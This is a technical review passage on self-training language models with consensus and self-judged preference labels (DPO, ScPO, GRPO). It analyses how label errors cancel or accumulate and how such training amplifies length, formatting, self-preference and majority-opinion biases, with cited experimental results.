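The bonus blocks only one shared direction. Other directions also change the answers to many questions at once, but keep the totals balanced. The strongest of these can grow instead, so a varied set of answers is weak evidence that training is going well.

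### Early updates and long training

Wilson and colleagues found that errors cancel and Ding found that they build up, but the two studies covered different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues compared updates at particular points in the first 20 steps, while Ding followed training until the questions were settled. In Ding's theory, the shared push begins as random noise, so measurements near the start would show almost nothing.

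Wilson and colleagues found a slight similarity between errors at different steps. This could be an early sign of such a push, but it could equally be a small, constant bias that never grows. Measuring the similarity until a language model collapses would help to distinguish the two.

Both studies imply that errors shared across questions are more dangerous than a high error rate. In both, larger batches average out unrelated errors but do little to reduce shared ones.

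### Which biases are shared errors?

"Bias" can refer to any systematic mistake, but some systematic mistakes affect far more questions than others. Forgetting to carry a digit in one sum usually affects only that sum, while a habit of answering 0 or choosing the first option in a multiple-choice list can affect thousands of questions.

The effect of a misconception depends on how many training questions involve it, not how many people hold it. Believing that heavy objects fall faster would affect many questions about mechanics, whereas being wrong about the capital of one country would affect few. Wilson and colleagues expect gold labels to have the greatest advantage where misconceptions are common, but they measured errors only in mathematics.

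Even if a mistake doesn't spread to other questions, repeated training on the same question can reinforce it. This may be why Lin and colleagues found that models lost so many correct answers on problems they were trained on repeatedly, while Wilson and colleagues found more wrong answers corrected than correct answers lost on new problems.

An experiment by He and colleagues shows that one wrong answer may have little effect on other questions. They trained Qwen3 1.7B separately on each of six problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded confidence. The response with the highest reward was usually wrong, but the model still learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. These two were favourable cases, because training on them directly had also corrected them.

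### What carries over to DPO

Both October studies used policy gradients, the family of reinforcement-learning methods that raise the probability of responses in proportion to their reward. DPO's first step has a similar form. Over many pairs, its direction is the weighted sum

$$\sum_i w_i\,(g_{w,i}-g_{l,i}),$$

where w_i is the weight of pair i, and g_w and g_l are the gradients for its chosen and rejected responses, as before. This is also a single update summed over many questions, so unrelated errors should tend to cancel here too.

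*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) gives a more formal link by proving that GRPO, the method Wilson and colleagues used, also adds up differences between the gradients of better and worse responses when rewards depend only on whether a response is right or wrong. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), however, argues that DPO "exits the policy gradient frame" and needs its own derivation. The two claims are compatible, because sums of the same gradient differences can point in different directions if the weights differ. ScPO also uses only two responses per question, so its errors may need more questions to cancel out.

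Swapping the two responses in a pair exactly reverses the pair's contribution to the first step. If a random share ε of equally weighted pairs is inverted, the expected first step is again (1 − 2ε) times what it would be with no pairs inverted. In ScPO's MATH experiment, the share of helpful pairs was 57 percentage points higher than the share of inverted ones. If pairs with two wrong answers cancelled out and the inverted pairs were otherwise typical, the first step would have the same direction as with perfect pairs but 57% of the length.

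Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, studied flipped labels in DPO using a simplified model in which a preference is a direction in space. They argue that random flips shrink the estimate without changing its direction, at least with plentiful, symmetrical data, while flips that depend on a feature of the responses can change its direction. In simulations with 10% to 40% of labels flipped, DPO's estimate was off by an average of about 22 degrees with random flips and 34 degrees with feature-dependent ones. With correct labels the error was about 9 degrees in both cases, so random flips also added substantial error in finite data.

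*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives an upper bound on a DPO-trained model's error that doesn't depend on whether the label errors are in the same direction. Unrelated errors may therefore do much less harm than the bound allows.

Because ScPO fixes its labels within each round, a shared push can't affect the votes until the next round, but the labels become less useful as the model changes. At step 20 of their reinforcement-learning run, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the model's responses with the original model's majority answers. These old answers were correct on 33% of questions, compared with 35% for fresh votes. But the update they produced moved only 63% as far in the gold direction as gold labels would have, compared with 98% for fresh votes.

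The comparison with policy gradients becomes less reliable when DPO goes through the same pairs many times, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks opposite to their labels. Suppose 20% of the pairs are inverted, and training has taught the model to prefer the correct response by a margin of 2, as measured inside the sigmoid. Each helpful pair then has a weight of 0.12 and each inverted pair has a weight of 0.88, so the inverted pairs supply about 65% of the total. Further passes could therefore teach the model the individual mistakes that had cancelled out at first.

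Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on about 20,000 comparisons of chat responses. After two passes through the data, its win rate against a model trained on the original labels was 45.9% with 10% of the labels flipped at random, and 34.5% with 30% flipped. This could mean that it had learned the wrong labels, or that it had learned less in the same time because its steps were smaller. Plain DPO's win rate was about 30% after one pass and averaged 41% after two, so there is no sign that the second pass lowered it, but two passes are too few to show the effect of many.

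## Does the training also strengthen biases of length, style and opinion?

Habits such as writing long answers or using bullet points can affect a model's answers to almost any question, so they could easily become shared errors. Experiments with DPO show that training on a model's own answers can strengthen such habits when a reward model, or the model itself, ranks the answers. None of the new experiments in this section used a consensus score, so any conclusion about consensus pairs is an inference that depends on whether common answers differ from rare ones in length, style or opinion.

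### Longer answers

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, used DPO to train Mistral 7B on 60,000 preference pairs. Other models wrote the responses for one run and Mistral wrote them for another, and the same small reward model, PairRM, ranked both sets. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model trained on other models' responses wrote 1,623 characters on average, and the one trained on its own wrote 2,198. The model trained on its own responses had a win rate 8.8 points higher, but only 2.9 points higher after correction for length, so much of its advantage seems to have come from writing longer answers.

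Repeating the cycle made the answers longer still. Shen and colleagues found that chosen and rejected responses were much more alike when Mistral had written both (an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.64). They suggest that such similar responses are hard for a reward model to rank, and that forcing the model to tell them apart leads to oversized updates and long, uninformative answers. This is only a hypothesis, because they did not test the effect of similarity on its own. Alternatively, PairRM may score longer responses slightly higher. The difference in length within Mistral's own pairs can't have been large, since the reported log-probabilities imply that chosen and rejected responses both averaged roughly 400 tokens, but even a slight bias could build up over several rounds.

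Their corrected loss changes how much each pair counts. Let s_θ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the model in training, and s_ref the same difference under the reference model. Ordinary DPO uses s_θ − s_ref. The corrected version is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\big(\beta\,(s_\theta-(1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{ref}})\big) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

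The second part is a likelihood term like the one in ScPO, with strength λ. The new element is α, a small positive number. At the start of training, the size of a pair's DPO update is proportional to σ(αβs_ref), so pairs on which the reference model agrees with the reward model count for more. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, this factor is 0.55 if s_ref is 40 and 0.45 if it is −40, whereas plain DPO gives 0.5 in both cases.

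Longer responses usually have lower total probabilities, so the change also gives more weight to pairs whose chosen response is shorter. Part of the benefit may therefore come from an indirect length penalty. However, the model learns most from responses to which it already assigns high probability, which could strengthen its other habits.

On the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo, the change produced much shorter answers than the other losses, with competitive benchmark scores. SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides each log-probability by the response's length, produced the longest answers. However, compared with SPPO, another method that trains in rounds, the change gave shorter answers for Llama-3 8B (1,977 characters against 2,066) but longer ones for Mistral 7B (2,423 against 2,163).

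Answers can also get longer when a model grades itself. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three rounds of DPO on the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, using its own written grades to rank the responses:

| | Characters per answer | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,549 | 16.1% | 23.5% |
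| Round 1 | 1,916 | 26.1% | 26.7% |
| Round 2 | 2,446 | 27.2% | 24.8% |
| Round 3 | 2,871 | 28.4% | 24.0% |

The ordinary win rate rose in every round, but the length-corrected rate fell after the first and ended almost where it began.

A vote on final answers does not depend on length, so it can favour longer responses only if they reach the common answer more often. A similarity score can favour longer responses directly, as one embedding model did in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

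### Lists and bold text

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measured judges' preferences for formatting by comparing responses that had a feature, such as bold text, with copies from which it had been removed. A neutral judge would prefer each version half of the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of comparisons and the version with a list in 75.75%. ArmoRM, the reward model in several of the DPO experiments discussed earlier, preferred the version with bold text in 98% of comparisons but the version with a list in only 50.5%.

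A little biased data is enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons without bold text, and it still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time. When they added pairs that favoured bold text, which made up only 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 88%.

They then used four reward models to rank Llama-3 8B Instruct's own responses, and trained it with DPO on the best and worst of five. After training, the model used more bold text and more lists whichever reward model had ranked the responses, including one that had shown almost no preference for lists (51%). Formatting may have increased in that case because it often accompanied other qualities that the reward model did prefer.

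Training in rounds made the formatting bias stronger. Zhang and colleagues used a version of Llama-3 8B that formatted its responses less heavily, and a reward model that favoured bold text and lists. They trained one copy with offline DPO, using 60,000 prompts in a single round. They trained another with online iterative DPO, using three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with new responses and an updated reference model each time. After one round, the second copy was about as biased as the first was after all 60,000 prompts, and by the end it was significantly more biased. Both used the same number of prompts, so the difference came from repeatedly ranking new responses and updating the reference model.

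One attempt to correct the reward model deleted every comparison that contained bold text or lists, but this removed 57% of the data and made the model less accurate. Training the model to produce two scores, one of which absorbed the preference for formatting, worked better. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5%, and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy.

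Ranking responses by similarity may favour common formatting, because similarity scores compare whole texts. If seven of ten responses use bullet points, the shared formatting alone may raise their similarity scores, so the chosen response will probably have bullet points too. Each round of training would then make bullet points more common in the responses compared in the next round. Voting on final answers has no built-in bias towards any format.

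### Judging one's own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own writing, or similar writing, above equally good work by others. Zhang and colleagues may have seen an example when they ranked well-known models with a reward model built on Llama. Even after they corrected for bold text and lists, a fine-tuned Llama-3 8B ranked above a version of GPT-4. They think the reward model probably favours text from Llama models.

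When a model grades only its own responses, it cannot rank them above another author's, but it can still give higher grades to the responses most typical of its style. Training would then make that style more common.

One safeguard is to require several internal judgements to agree. Zhou and colleagues compared two judgements from one model. For the first, they asked it which response was better. For the second, they calculated the reward implied by DPO, β log ρ(y), which is higher for responses that training has made more probable. During ordinary self-judging, the two disagreed on 50% to 52% of new pairs. Random choices would disagree on 50%, so one judgement gave almost no information about the other.

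The SCIR method adds a loss that trains the two judgements to agree, and applies DPO only to pairs on which they agree. It also averages the written judgement over four prompts, some with the responses in reverse order, and penalises length in later rounds. Three rounds of SCIR raised the length-corrected win rate of a fine-tuned Mistral 7B from 10.8% to 24.9%. Ordinary self-judging left it at 10.7%, and an external reward model raised it to 15.9%.

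Along with these gains, answers grew from 953 to 1,941 characters despite the length penalty. Accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed (36.6% before and 36.5% after). Zhou and colleagues also repeated the final round, leaving out one part of the method at a time. The win rate reached 22.4% without the selection of pairs and 22.7% without the agreement loss, so each made a modest difference in that round.

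On a standard test of reward models, the two judgements were more accurate when they agreed than either was alone. But training them to agree could also introduce the same mistakes into both.

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, compared judgements across rounds instead. The current model and its predecessor both rank five responses by the reward implied by DPO. If τ is the average Kendall's tau between the two rankings, the consistency is C = (1 + τ)/2. Training then uses

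$$C\,\ell(y_w,y_l) + (1-C)\,\ell(y_l,y_w),$$

where ℓ is the DPO loss for a pair, with the chosen response written first. The second part applies the same loss with the labels reversed, which keeps the model from becoming too certain. For a single pair, plain DPO always rewards a wider margin, whereas this loss is smallest when the sigmoid of the margin equals C. With the C of 0.73 measured in one round, the best margin is about 1.

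The table shows average accuracy on five reasoning and question-answering tests.

| Training | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 80.24 | 49.35 |
| Two rounds of self-ranking | 80.71 | 40.08 |
| Self-ranking with a fixed C | 81.29 | 49.95 |
| CREAM | 83.37 | 50.51 |
| External reward model | 82.12 | 59.35 |

For Llama-2, ordinary self-ranking caused a drop of more than nine points. A fixed C prevented the whole drop, so softening the labels provided most of the protection and measuring consistency added little. CREAM also uses the same C for every pair in a round, so it can't single out doubtful pairs.

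Consistency between rounds doesn't guarantee accuracy either. With CREAM, it rose to 0.92 in the following round, but two successive models with the same bias would also agree on how to rank responses.

### When several judges share an error

Agreement is strong evidence only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges label responses as good or bad, and each gets 20% wrong. If their errors are independent, only about 1.5% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong. But if half of each judge's errors come from a flaw that misleads all three on the same 10% of responses, about 14% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. With ten such judges the figure would be 27%, because more judges agree unanimously less often on other responses but still always agree on those affected by the shared flaw.

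This matters for DMAPO, the method in *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026). DMAPO uses three copies of Qwen3 8B as judges: one grades helpfulness, one factual accuracy and one conciseness. A fourth copy can lower the grades slightly if it finds flaws in the response. Mistral 7B wrote about 54,000 responses, and DMAPO kept only the 1,871 (3.45%) that the judges all graded high or all graded low, with little variation between grades.

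The main experiment used KTO, a loss computed on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable rather than on pairs. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 7.41 to 7.50. DPO on the 742 pairs available in the same data gave 7.35, slightly below the score before training but above the 7.08 from DPO on 10,000 standard pairs.

Yao and colleagues also replaced the Qwen judges with Llama-3.1 70B or GPT-4o mini. Between 71% and 75% of the selected responses stayed the same, and MT-Bench scores were nearly identical. This could mean that the method is robust, or that the models share preferences. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, which took no part in the selection, both preferred DMAPO's answers to those of competing methods, but they may share some of those preferences too. Yao and colleagues warn that consensus does not guarantee correctness.

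The conciseness judge may have introduced its own bias. The model's MT-Bench score for mathematics fell from 6.45 to 5.70, and Yao and colleagues suggest the judge penalised the long derivations mathematics questions need. A shortage of mathematics prompts could also explain the drop, and DPO on standard pairs caused a larger drop.

Using responses from several models might be a more direct way to avoid one model's habits. *TSO* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2024) did this to train a 66-billion-parameter model. Half of the training pairs came from that model's own responses. In the other half, people or a 175-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and older or smaller models wrote the rejected ones. Over three stages, the model's score on AlignBench, a ten-point test of Chinese-language assistants, rose from 6.08 to 6.96. When the model trained only on its own responses, ranked by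 an external model, it reached 6.21.

Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the variety of the responses. But the mixed data also included human writing and answers from a much larger model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quality. It still shows that good rankings may not be enough when every response comes from the same model.

A consensus vote faces the same problem as a panel of similar judges, because its samples all come from one set of parameters.

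### Majority opinions

DPO can exaggerate the majority opinion even when the labels are accurate. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an international opinion survey. GPT-3.5 turned the survey questions into short dialogues and wrote a response for each opinion. In the preference pairs, the chosen responses expressed each opinion in proportion to the share of people in a country who held it, while the rejected responses expressed other opinions at random. The pairs were therefore based on human preferences rather than votes among a model's own answers.

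They measured the distance between the model's distribution of opinions and the survey's. This distance is zero when the two match. The table gives results for Pythia 2.8B.

| Country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO more than doubled the distance in every country. As training continued, the model increasingly favoured the chosen response in pairs that expressed the most common opinion and the rejected response in pairs that expressed the least common one.

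A simple calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose that a share p of the pairs prefer opinion A to opinion B, and the rest prefer B to A. The DPO loss is smallest when

$$\frac{\rho(A)}{\rho(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the reference model already gives A 60% of the time and p is 0.6, then with β = 1 the trained model gives A 69% of the time. This is because the 60–40 odds in the labels multiply the reference model's own 60–40 odds. A smaller β raises the share further, to 77% with β = 0.5 and about 99% with β = 0.1. Real training may stop before it reaches these values.

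In the corrected method, the model generates an opinion before the response. One part of the loss matches the distribution of these opinions to the survey proportions, and the DPO part trains the model to express the opinion it generated. Training on the DPO part alone did not fix the distribution, so the correction requires the right proportions, which can't be obtained from a model's own votes.

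Voting would exaggerate the majority further, because it turns each split vote into a single winner. Suppose a model gives one of two opinions 60% of the time on many similar questions. With eight samples per question, that opinion wins about 77% of the votes that aren't tied. If these winners became the labels, with equal weights and ScPO's β of 0.5, the DPO loss would be smallest when the model gave the majority opinion about 95% of the time. If the labels kept the original 60/40 split instead, the loss would be smallest at 77%.

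### Rare but valid answers

Many questions have more than one good answer. Suppose a model is asked eight times for a prime number between 10 and 20, and it answers 11 five times, 13 twice and 17 once. All eight answers are correct, but ScPO would still choose a response with 11 and reject the one with 17. Training could make 17 less likely without changing the model's accuracy, so a test that only marks answers right or wrong wouldn't detect the loss.

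The same could happen with unusual interpretations of a poem, minority political views or less common but correct translations. Similarity scores don't prevent this, because they favour the typical response.

No study described here measured social bias, or the variety of valid answers, after DPO on consensus pairs. ScPO's rising vote shares show that answers became more uniform, but this was partly the aim, because each question has a single correct answer. DMAPO's selected responses covered 184 of 200 topic clusters, compared with 187 for a random selection of the same size, but this measures variety in the training data, not in the trained model's answers. Roe and colleagues measured how seeded traits changed under repeated DPO, but did not rank responses by votes.

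Researchers could adapt the design of *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) for a direct test. The paper compares social bias in models trained repeatedly on synthetic biographies with bias in models trained repeatedly without them. A version for consensus pairs would also need a control group trained on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected labels assigned at random. Any bias that grew only in the consensus group would be due to the ranking, not to repeated training on the model's own text.
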